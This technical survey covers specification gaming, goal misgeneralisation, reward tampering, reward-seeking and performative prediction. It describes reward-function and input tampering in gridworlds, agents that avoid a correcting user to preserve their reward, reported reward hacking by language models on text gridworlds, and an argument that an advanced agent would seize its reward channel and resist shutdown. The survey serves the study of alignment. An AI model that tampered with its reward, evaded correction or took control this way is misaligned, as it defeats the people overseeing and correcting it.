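# When an Agent's Actions Shape the Data It Is Scored On: Specification Gaming, Goal Misgeneralisation and Reward-Seeking

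## How an agent's actions reach its own score

Machine learning fits a program to data instead of having people write its rules. The fitting needs a score that measures how well the program does. A learning system can often raise that score either by doing its task better or by producing outputs that change the people, records or cases the score is computed from. For example, a news site's recommender can raise its score by learning what its readers like, but the score can also rise because the readers it bores leave. AI safety researchers study when a system finds the second way, and what goals it then carries into new situations.

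In supervised learning, a model predicts an outcome y from an input x. For example, it might use what a site knows about a visitor to predict whether they will click. Its score is a loss, which grows with the error, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the program is an agent that takes actions, and its score is a reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual formal model, a Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. The next state depends on both, and a reward function assigns a number to the state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

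### The fixed-data assumption

Supervised learning rests on an assumption about where the data come from. Its usual name is i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed": every example is a fresh draw from one fixed distribution D, and nothing the model predicted yesterday alters what arrives today. The score of a model with parameters θ is then its average loss ℓ over that distribution:

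Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with each example z = (x, y) drawn from D.

Here θ affects the result only through the loss on given examples, so better prediction is the only way to bring the risk down.

Deployment breaks the assumption because somebody acts on the predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the theory of predictions that influence their own targets, replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying model θ. The risk becomes Risk(θ, D(θ)), so θ affects both the predictions and the data they are scored on. In their examples, acting on a prediction can make it more or less accurate. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, and drivers switch to it and fill it. *Environment and Distribution Shift*,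 a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the hypothetical example of a lender who finds that applicants in Oxfords repay and applicants in sneakers default, and who starts lending on that basis. Applicants who hear of the rule can buy Oxfords, and the shoes then stop being useful for predicting repayment.

A model's output affects the data it is scored on only if a person or a machine acts differently because of it. A forecast that nobody sees has no such effect, which is why the economists Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions from public ones in a 1954 argument that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a recent review, is therefore too broad in claiming that this feedback occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people.

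### A higher score without better predictions

In an invented example, a recommender has 900 users of type A, whose clicks it predicts correctly 90% of the time, and 900 of type B, whose clicks it predicts correctly 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75%. If its recommendations drive away 800 of the type B users, type B makes up a tenth of the remaining users, and overall accuracy rises to 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 87%.

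The recommender has not become better at predicting any user's clicks. With one prediction per user, it used to get 1,350 right and now gets 870 right. Its percentage of correct predictions rose because most of the hard cases are no longer counted. To reach 87% with both halves of the audience still in place, it would have had to raise its accuracy on type B from 60% to 84%.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner have a piece of bookkeeping that separates the two kinds of gain. Let φ be the model now in use and θ its replacement. Then

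Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's loss on today's population, and they call reducing it "learning". The bracket is the change in the new model's loss that comes from moving the population, and they call this "steering". If we count errors as the loss, the invented recommender's first term is still 25% and its bracket is minus 12 points, so all of its improvement comes from steering.

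Such a result can arise without anyone designing it and without the learner looking ahead. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) describes a case with two groups that start with 1,000 users each, where users are less likely to stay the higher the model's error on them. The classifier is about equally accurate on both groups at first, but random fluctuations leave one group slightly smaller. Retraining on the average loss then favours the larger group, so the smaller one gets worse predictions and loses more users. After 500 rounds almost none of the smaller group remain, although each round of training only fitted the model to the users present at the time.

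### Shifts that a system causes itself

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own predictions or actions. A crash predictor trained on summer driving will receive different data when it snows in winter, but this shift is not ADS because the weather caused it.

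Two kinds of shift are common. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x). For example, a media outlet that runs inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and alienate moderates, leaving a different set of people to predict. Concept shift is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, P(y|x), as when the same people behave differently. Krueger and colleagues point to the illusory truth effect, in which exposure to a fake news story makes it seem more accurate, and so presumably raises later interest in such content. In the invented recommender, the departure of type B is covariate shift. If they had all stayed and the feed had narrowed their tastes until the same model could predict 84% of their clicks, accuracy would still have been 87%, but the cause would have been concept shift.

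Designers sometimes want ADS. When an alarm warns a driver of an imminent collision and the driver brakes in time, the alarm has worked, even though its prediction turns out false. Krueger and colleagues use this case to argue that a shift should be judged by whether it agrees with the system's purpose. The alarm is meant to reduce collisions, but a news recommender is not meant to lose the readers who are hard to predict.

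Plain accuracy lowers a model's score for a warning that saved a patient and raises it for a forecast that helped cause a death. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of each. In the first, a model warns when patients with sepsis are likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the pressure holds, and a later audit finds that the model overestimated the risk. Models paired with the most successful treatments may therefore appear the least accurate. In the second, a hospital withholds ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, from patients whose predicted survival is under 10%. The model gives a transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance. The patient goes without ECMO and dies, and after retraining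 on such deaths the model puts the chance at zero. The same problem can arise wherever a prediction affects the outcome it is scored against.

A reinforcement learning agent is meant to change its surroundings. In the running example of Everitt and colleagues, an agent on a grid gains a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses a point for each rock there. A policy that moved nothing would be useless. But training reinforces whatever changes raise the total, including changes the designers never considered. The designers can try to penalise unwanted changes in the reward, though it is hard to cover them all, or they can limit what the learner is able to discover. Myopic learners, which are meant to optimise only the current step's reward or loss, are an attempt to do the second. The benefit of shifting the data comes later, so a learner that truly ignored later effects would have no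 reason to shift it.

### Three routes to a higher score

The invented recommender, still at 75% accuracy with all 1,800 users, can reach 87% in three ways. It can improve at the task by learning to predict type B with 84% accuracy. It can change who or what gets scored, by losing 800 users or by making users' tastes more uniform. And it can change what the system records. At 75% accuracy the log holds 450 misses, and a program with write access could delete 248 of them to raise the figure to 87% without changing the users or the predictions. An engineer who looks only at the percentage cannot tell which of these happened.

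Interfering with the record is a form of what Everitt and colleagues call reward tampering. They distinguish the intended reward, which tracks the task, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives from a physical process. An agent tampers when it improperly influences that process. It may alter the reward function, either through its code or through the feedback that trains it, or it may alter the information about the world that the function receives as input. One of their examples uses a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable enough agent could in principle use the bug to set its own score from inside the game.

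When people do the scoring, it is hard to separate changing the cases from changing the record. A recommender's user is one of the cases, but the user's clicks and likes are also part of how the system is scored. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, imagine a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. They find no clear distinction between satisfying such users' preferences and influencing them to have preferences that are easier to satisfy. If social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to collect likes, as some have hypothesised, Everitt and colleagues would count that as tampering. Krueger and colleagues treat much the same influence as auto-induced distributional shift (ADS). The distinction still matters because the remedies differ, and locking the log file, for example, would not undo a change in users'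 tastes.

### Gaming, misgeneralisation and reward-seeking

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective while failing its intent. Krakovna and colleagues describe a task in which the designers wanted a red Lego block stacked on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues also discuss reward tampering as a kind of specification gaming, whereas Everitt and colleagues use "tampering" only for interference with the reward process, so they would not apply the term to the flipped block.

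In goal misgeneralisation, a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. This can happen even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) apply the term when a model's behaviour fits an unintended goal and the model could have pursued the intended one. Their definition excludes agents that simply break down in the new setting, and it does not require the model to represent any goal internally.

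*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies two possible sources of misalignment: specification gaming, which arises from an incorrect specification, and goal misgeneralisation, which arises from a specification that leaves too much open. Some cases are hard to classify, as the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) notes, and the classification depends largely on whether the original reward function would still reward the behaviour in the new situation.

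In an older pair of terms, outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the learned policy pursues that objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) set out the distinction, but used inner alignment more narrowly, for models that themselves search among options according to an internal objective. Its toy example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for a door or for anything red.

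Reward-seeking is the newest of these terms and has the strictest definition. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the behaviour: a reward model in training, an evaluation, or a monitor after release. Earning high reward is not enough to make an agent reward-seeking. The paper excludes the well-known boat-racing agent that circled endlessly, hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race, because nothing suggests that it had any notion of being scored.

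### Four questions about the evidence

These distinctions lead to four questions about any system whose actions can affect how it is scored. Is an incentive to do so present? Does training reveal that incentive? Does the policy pursue it? Has the score itself become the goal? The first three questions use the vocabulary of Krueger and colleagues, and a yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next.

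An agent has an incentive towards a behaviour to the extent that the behaviour would raise its performance. This depends on the situation and the metric, and one can often establish it by analysis. The invented recommender has an incentive to lose type B users because it predicts them less well than type A users. If it predicted both types equally well, it would gain nothing when type B users left.

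An incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would come to act on it more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. For example, every supervised learner would score better by memorising the test set, and practitioners hide that incentive by keeping the test set out of training. Whether an incentive is revealed depends on the learning algorithm as well as the metric. A myopic recommender may never connect its recommendations with the later make-up of its audience, but in simulations Krueger and colleagues found that an outer loop, a second optimiser that selects among learners by their results, can reveal the incentive to change that audience.

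A learner pursues an incentive when it acts on it. A revealed incentive can still go unpursued, because working out which articles drive people away is too hard or because some other gain is larger, so the absence of the behaviour is weak evidence that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues note that the behaviour may also occur incidentally, with no revealed incentive behind it. The shrinking group in *Fairness Without Demographics* shows how far an audience can drift when each round of training fits only the current data. Attributing a shift in the users to the incentive therefore requires a comparison, ideally with a similar learner that cannot benefit from the shift.

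A record of high scores cannot show whether the score has become the goal that guides a policy. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that does what its developers intend and a model that does what it thinks the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Telling them apart requires changing the model's beliefs about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. A positive result would still leave open whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. It would also hold only for the kind of task tested, since a model may reason about graders on coding problems that resemble its training and fall back on simpler habits in ordinary chat.

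## Causal diagrams of the routes from action to reward

Designers can often use causal influence diagrams to work out, before training an agent, whether it would gain by influencing its own score. These diagrams map what can affect what in a decision problem, including every route by which an action could affect the reward. Everitt and colleagues used them to distinguish two kinds of reward tampering and to compare several agent designs meant to remove the incentive to tamper.

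### Reading a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram has three types of node. A square is a decision by the agent. A diamond is a utility, the quantity the agent maximises, which in reinforcement learning is the reward. A circle is a chance node, used for anything else that matters, such as the state of the world. Solid arrows represent causal influence. Dotted arrows lead into decisions and show what the agent knows when it chooses, which is all its policy can depend on. The arrows never form a loop, so anything that changes over time gets a separate node for each time step.

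Incentives depend on directed paths, which are chains of arrows that all point the same way. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) contrasts A → B → C, which is a directed path, with A ← B → C, which is not. In the second, A and C may move together because B affects both, but changing A would not change C.

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to reward. Influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a utility node. The agent must be able to affect X, and X must be able to affect the reward.

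Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply this rule to a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions. The influenced opinions therefore lie on a path from decision to utility, and the recommender may have an incentive to change them. The recommender would also benefit if it could set the user's original opinions, from before it acted, but these are not on such a path because no arrow leads to them from its decision.

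Formally, let U be the utility that follows from the agent's actual choice. Let U(X_d) be the utility if X alone took the value it would have had under another decision d, while everything else followed from the actual choice. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, the expected values of U and U(X_d) differ for some d.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a political post polarises the user who sees it. A polarised user clicks on it 60% of the time, and an unpolarised user would click on it 40% of the time. An apolitical post doesn't change opinions and gets clicks 50% of the time, so the political post is the optimal choice. If the user saw the political post but kept the opinions they would have had after the apolitical one, the click rate would fall from 60% to 40%, so the incentive is present. The incentive also determines the choice, because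 without the effect on opinions the apolitical post would get more clicks.

*Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the recommender for the number of clicks predicted by a separately trained model. The diagram then has no arrow from the user's influenced opinions to the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would click on if earlier posts had not influenced them, and it assumes that the user's original preferences are the ones that should count.

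Sometimes an agent can gain from influencing a variable only because it will use that variable as evidence. This happens when every directed path from the variable to the reward runs through the agent's own later actions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) distinguishes this incentive for information from an incentive for direct control. In its fitness tracker example, the incentive to change the step count or the tracker's firmware is for information, while the incentive to change the user's physical activity is for direct control.

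### What a diagram can rule out

An incentive requires a path in the diagram, but a path does not prove that the incentive exists. If polarised users in the invented example clicked on political posts no more often than other users, the incentive would be gone but the diagram would be the same. The theorem in *Agent Incentives* shows that no set of numbers can produce an incentive without a path, and that some set can when there is a path, though the system in question may have different numbers.

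The method also cannot compare the strength of two incentives. It requires knowledge of the causal structure, and an arrow left out by mistake can make a dangerous design look safe. An agent may change a variable even when it has no incentive to, since every optimal policy may change it as a side effect.

Showing that an incentive is present requires reward values as well as a causal diagram. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent that can rewire its reward, fixing every future reward at a value higher than any it could earn legitimately. Rewiring therefore yields the higher total, so the optimal policy rewires. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) derives conditions under which agents whose reward depends on observations instead of the true state earn more reward by manipulating a measurement than by doing the task.

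All of these results describe optimal policies, and training does not always find one. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents received a reward for relieving needs that they could fill themselves, and the total return from this reward had a provable cap. Solving the task was optimal at every setting that the paper checked. Yet in both tasks tried, agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, relieved their needs and ended the episode without solving the task. A designer who had calculated the optimal policy would have wrongly expected the agents to solve it.

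### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

The observed reward at time t is R(Sₜ; Θᴿₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θᴿₜ describes the reward function at that time. An agent can tamper with Θᴿₜ itself or with the information about Sₜ that the function receives. A self-driving car would be tampering with the input if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. The concern predates the diagrams, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a hypothetical board-game agent that interferes with the sensor that counts the score.

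Everitt and colleagues work through both kinds in versions of their gridworld, where the agent is meant to bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area. In the version for reward-function tampering, two parameters set the points for a rock and for a diamond. Each parameter has its own tile, and standing on that tile switches the parameter between −1 and +1. The initial function wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent walks over a tile that represents the user, the user corrects both parameters.

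An agent that maximises observed reward sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. One rock and one diamond in the goal area are together worth 0 points under the intended function and 2 under the altered one. In the diagram, the tampering route is A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂. The first action changes the reward function, which changes the next reward. The designers wanted the agent to use A₁ → S₂ → R₂, in which the action changes the world and an unchanged function scores the result.

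In the input-tampering version, nobody can alter the reward function, but it no longer has access to the whole grid. It counts the diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area, which covers only the four tiles up and to the right of the agent. A special tile adds a fake diamond to the view of one of those four tiles. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures taped to the agent's camera lens, because they stay in view wherever the agent goes. Adding a fifth fake removes them all.

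The tampering route is now A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂. The agent steps onto the special tile (A₁), which changes how the world appears in its observations (Θᴼ₂). The next observation shows a diamond that does not exist (O₂), and the reward function counts it (R₂). To earn the most observed reward, the agent visits the tile until fake diamonds cover all four positions, then walks to the goal area. Solving the task without tampering takes only two moves, one up and one to the right, but the grid holds only one real diamond.

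### Where input tampering stops

Input tampering is a form of specification gaming, because the agent scores well without doing the task. But much specification gaming involves no tampering. If a reward function assigns high reward to a state that its designers never wanted, the agent can go to that state. The robot that flipped the red Lego block did this, and its reward function received accurate information about the height of the block's bottom face.

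Whether an action counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera records, and nobody would object. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering as changing the relationship between the observation and the task-relevant features of the world beyond its intended range. Tampering with the reward function likewise depends on treating some part of the world as the reward function. A plain Markov decision process has no such labels, so nothing distinguishes the parameter tiles from other tiles.

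The incentive to tamper also depends on whether the agent and the reward function use the same observation. If they do, an agent that covers the lens loses information it may need for later decisions. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover it and still see where it is going, so the net incentive to tamper is stronger. Sharing an observation is only a partial defence. The agent with the fake diamonds shares its view with the reward function, but its best policy is still to cover the whole view.

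*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests language models on text versions of an older set of gridworlds. In one, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can make dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points of observed reward and 3.41 on a hidden measure of real performance, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. GPT-5-mini's gap shows that the observation channel can inflate a model's score, but it doesn't show that the model was trying to inflate it, because the prompts described neither the goal nor the reward.

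### Designs that protect the reward function

Everitt and colleagues doubt that locking away or encrypting the reward process would stop a sufficiently capable agent from tampering with it, and they look for designs in which tampering brings the agent no benefit.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one such design in 2007 for agents able to rewrite their own code. A standard agent choosing a plan at time k maximises the expected value of Σ R(Sₜ; Θᴿₜ), scoring each future state with the reward function in force at that time. Under current-reward-function optimisation, it maximises the expected value of Σ R(Sₜ; Θᴿₖ), scoring every future state with the function in force now, so rewriting a future function no longer adds to the total. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made the related suggestion that an agent that plans with a model of the world could receive negative reward for planning to replace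 its reward function, while the original function is still in place.

The reward function may still change, and the agent's later actions will follow the new one. For example, the agent might push rocks into the goal area and later push them out again to make room for diamonds. The consequences depend on whether the agent accounts for such changes when planning.

An agent that anticipates changes to its reward function has a reason to prevent them. A new reward function would redirect its later actions, and it scores the resulting states by its present function. The path is A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. Everitt and colleagues claim that the only instrumental goal such an agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. In the gridworld, the agent gathers rocks, leaves the parameter tiles alone and avoids the user. It has no incentive to inflate its score, but by avoiding the user it also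 evades correction.

The alternative is an agent that plans as if it would control all its future actions and keep today's objective. According to the corresponding claim, it has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. In the gridworld it neither avoids the user nor touches the parameter tiles, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds as intended. This design gives the agent no reason to shape the people who set its goals, so *The Veto Variable* (2026) is too general when it concludes from this literature that an agent treats those people as one more part of the environment to shape.

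Both claims assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect it, the agent may rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Both also assume that rewards depend on states of the world and not on later versions of the reward function. Otherwise, the agent would again have a reason to alter those versions. The claim about agents that plan for changes also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. If it does, the agent may modify the function to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

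Neither design is better for every purpose, because planning for changes protects the reward function against accidents, while ignoring them lets users change it. Developers may choose between the designs unintentionally when they pick a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of actions given what the agent will actually do next, plan for changes. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action at every later step, may ignore them.

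Another approach lets an agent expect corrections without resisting them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, a 2020 paper by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent cannot manipulate which reward function it learns. In one of the paper's examples of manipulation, an algorithm asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward when the user enters it correctly, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

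Direct learning is one way to make the process uninfluenceable. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward, which it never observes, and treats the user's words and actions as evidence about it. The claim is that the agent's only instrumental goal for this evidence is to make it more informative. In the gridworld, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. The assumptions mirror those for current-reward-function optimisation. The user's data must affect the world only through the agent, must not enter the reward directly, and must carry information only about the intended reward. If the data also revealed how the world works, the agent could have an incentive to influence the data for that reason.

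Direct learning also depends on how the designers specify the relationship between evidence and the intended reward. Since the agent never observes that reward, it cannot learn the relationship from experience. Suppose an agent initially considers the user equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and the user says "diamonds". If the designers have specified that users name the right object 90% of the time, the agent becomes 90% confident that the user wants diamonds. If they have specified 50%, it learns nothing from the correction and has no reason to obey it. The usual assumption that users pursue their goals more or less rationally also fails for data that the agent has corrupted. An agent seeking more information can also cause harm, for instance by forcefully interrogating the user.

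With a counterfactual reward function, the designers don't have to specify that relationship. They choose a fixed, safe policy, and the agent predicts which reward function the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed that policy. The agent then maximises this hypothetical function in the real world. If the safe policy in the gridworld is to go to the user and stay there, the agent predicts that the user would have ended up rewarding diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Under the same three assumptions as for an agent that plans for changes, its only instrumental goal for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one.

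For this to work, the agent must be able to learn how users form and update reward functions, and that process must run the same way in the hypothetical world as in the real one. If the process differs between the two, the prediction will be wrong. Even an accurate prediction can make the agent ignore a real correction. A user who objects to damage the agent caused might never have objected under the safe policy, because the damage would not have happened.

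An agent can combine these approaches by learning its objective in one of the uninfluenceable ways and ignoring, when it plans, any later change to the learning process. It then has no reason to resist if users switch that process off. A related technique, decoupled feedback, collects judgements on hypothetical behaviour instead of on what the agent has done.

### Designs that protect the inputs

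One defence against fake observations is a history-based reward function, which receives every action and observation so far rather than only the latest observation. Its reward can therefore depend on which policy the agent has followed. In the gridworld, it could reward only an agent that moved up, moved right and stopped. Everitt and colleagues claim that whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering.

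The claim guarantees that such a function exists but does not help anyone find it. Designers who already knew the right policy could program it directly, without any reward. The assumption can also fail in an unpredictable environment, where observations may reveal too little for any policy to do the task reliably. A history-based reward also cannot stop an agent from replacing the reward function, because the original function can no longer penalise the agent after being replaced.

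Belief-based rewards, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, are calculated from the agent's own estimate of the state of the world. The agent plans with a predictive model that summarises its past actions and observations in a belief state. If the agent tapes fake diamonds to its lens, the belief state includes information about that action, so an accurate model would still place the real diamond where it was. A reward function based on that belief would give no reward for the fakes.

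This moves the problem to the predictive model. One model might represent "90% sure of state 1" as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour with the second. An agent that plans for changes to its predictive model may therefore try to preserve the model, even against useful retraining, or to ensure that any new model has a matching reward function. An agent that ignores these changes has no instrumental goal to influence its model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. If an outsider could read the model and act on it, for example, the agent might benefit from altering it.

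Even then, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can score well by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is done. The gridworld meets this condition because the view starts out clear and the agent can clear it again.

Everitt and colleagues proved their claims for idealised agents and left practical algorithms and tests to later work. Researchers have since extended the diagrams. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention and shows that the graphical criteria for instrumental control incentives also apply to it. Such criteria can also guide path-specific objectives, which reward effects along only some routes. Related frameworks cover several agents at once, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists defining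 honesty, deception and manipulation among their uses.

### Would an advanced agent take the route?

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive changes nothing unless it enters the agent's decision problem. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover the incentive and act on it. Their agent has to work out where its reward comes from using its observations, because it does not start with a diagram of its situation.

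In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument using an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. Two models explain the agent's experience equally well. The reward equals the number on the box in the "distal" model and the number the camera records in the "proximal" model.

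The agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper with another number in front of the camera. The reward then follows the paper, so the distal model is wrong. No observation could refute the proximal model, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. The agent's best long-term plan is then to control what the camera records and to stop anyone from interfering, including people who would switch it off. The paper has the same effect as the fake diamonds on the lens. The University of Oxford's news item about the research, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, adds that such an agent would compete with people for energy, including the energy they need to grow food.

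Cohen sets out six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some plan for taking control exists.
6. It can beat weaker opponents in any game that it is possible to win.

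Cohen describes cases where an assumption fails. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is so much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth simulating a chess game that the program would never test the alternative. An agent with a short horizon may lose more reward by experimenting than it expects to gain. Suppose that a test loses the agent 5 points of reward, that the agent gives the proximal model a 1% chance of being right, and that control of the camera would bring an extra 0.1 points per step. Over N steps the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.1 × N, which exceeds 5 only if N is above 5,000. These figures are invented, but they show how the assumptions about bias, the reward lost by testing, and horizon interact. A short horizon is still not a complete safeguard, because an agent that maximises reward until a clock runs out might break the clock.

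An interviewer suggests putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training, to show the agent that tampering does not count. Cohen replies that the agent would need some signal that the reward is wrong, such as someone pressing a button. The proximal model then needs only a small change, so that reward equals the number the camera records unless someone has pressed the button. He concedes that many such complications might eventually bias an agent towards the distal model, and would like researchers to investigate this.

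Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* raises a more basic objection. Turner argues that the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen some patterns of behaviour over others, and that the resulting policy need not care about reward or even represent it. Turner also describes how a policy could come to care about reward: if thoughts about getting reward happen to precede rewarded actions, training will strengthen those thoughts too.

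Cohen answers first that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games must find out what counts as success in each one, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. The agent can then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls the observation reward. Second, he finds it implausible that an agent could obtain far more reward than any person without trying to. The interviewers counter that evolution selected people for reproductive success without making most of them pursue it. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens, whereas a learning algorithm can use a model of the world to train a policy on situations that have not yet arisen.

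The answer about unfamiliar games is persuasive for agents that keep learning their objective after release. It is less persuasive for a policy that stops learning when training ends, because such a policy may keep a habit in situations where it no longer earns reward, as the agent that ran past the coin did. Cohen calls such agents insufficiently open-minded and expects the flaw to limit their abilities, but this is a prediction about future systems that cannot be tested with the diagrams.

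## Theory of data and preferences that respond to the optimiser

A causal diagram can show that a model's output affects its own score, but not how strongly, or where repeated retraining will lead. Performative prediction, a branch of learning theory, deals with those questions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded it in the original *Performative Prediction*. They call D(θ) the distribution map, and a model's average loss on the data it produces its performative risk:

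PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The map depends only on the currently deployed model, so deploying the same model twice gives the same data both times, regardless of what was deployed in between. The basic theory therefore does not cover users who leave and stay away.

### Stable and optimal predictions

A model is performatively stable if, on the data it produces, no other model has a lower loss. Formally, θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)), so retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it minimises PR(θ), the loss a model would have on the data it would itself produce. Engineers can check stability with the data they have, but to check optimality they would need to know how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

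In an invented example, a forecaster publishes a single number θ and people react to it. The outcome then has mean 1 + 0.5θ and variance 1 − 0.2θ, so a higher forecast raises the outcome and also makes it less variable. The loss is squared error, whose expected value is the variance plus the squared gap between the forecast and the mean:

PR(θ) = (1 − 0.2θ) + (1 − 0.5θ)².

The stable forecast equals the mean outcome it brings about, so θ = 1 + 0.5θ, which gives θ = 2. The gap is zero, so the risk is just the variance, 0.60. Setting the slope of PR to zero gives −0.2 − (1 − 0.5θ) = 0, so the optimal forecast is θ = 2.4. The mean outcome is then 2.2, so the forecast is 0.2 too high, but the risk falls to 0.52 + 0.04 = 0.56. This deliberately wrong forecast scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict, reducing the variance by more than its error adds to the risk.

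When the change is split into learning and steering, all of the improvement comes from steering. On the data that the stable forecast produces, a forecast of 2.4 would have a risk of 0.76, which is 0.16 worse than the stable forecast. Moving the data then lowers the risk by 0.20, to 0.56. Retraining would undo this gain. On the data that 2.4 produces, the best forecast is 2.2, and further rounds give 2.1, 2.05 and so on towards 2. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) makes the general point that an optimal model need not be the best model for its own data.

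Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the feedback. The stable θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both 0.2 and X = +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75%, which is the true probability. The optimal model predicts 83% when the true probability is 77%. It still has a lower expected loss than the stable model, because its overconfidence makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

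### When retraining converges

Retraining on each new batch of data is the usual response when data shift. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a unique stable model if the data respond gently enough and the loss is well behaved. Their conditions use three constants:

- ε limits how far the data move. The earth mover's distance between D(θ) and D(θ′), which is the least average distance one must shift probability to turn one into the other, is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′.
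- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as θ varies. A loss with γ above zero is "strongly convex".
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.

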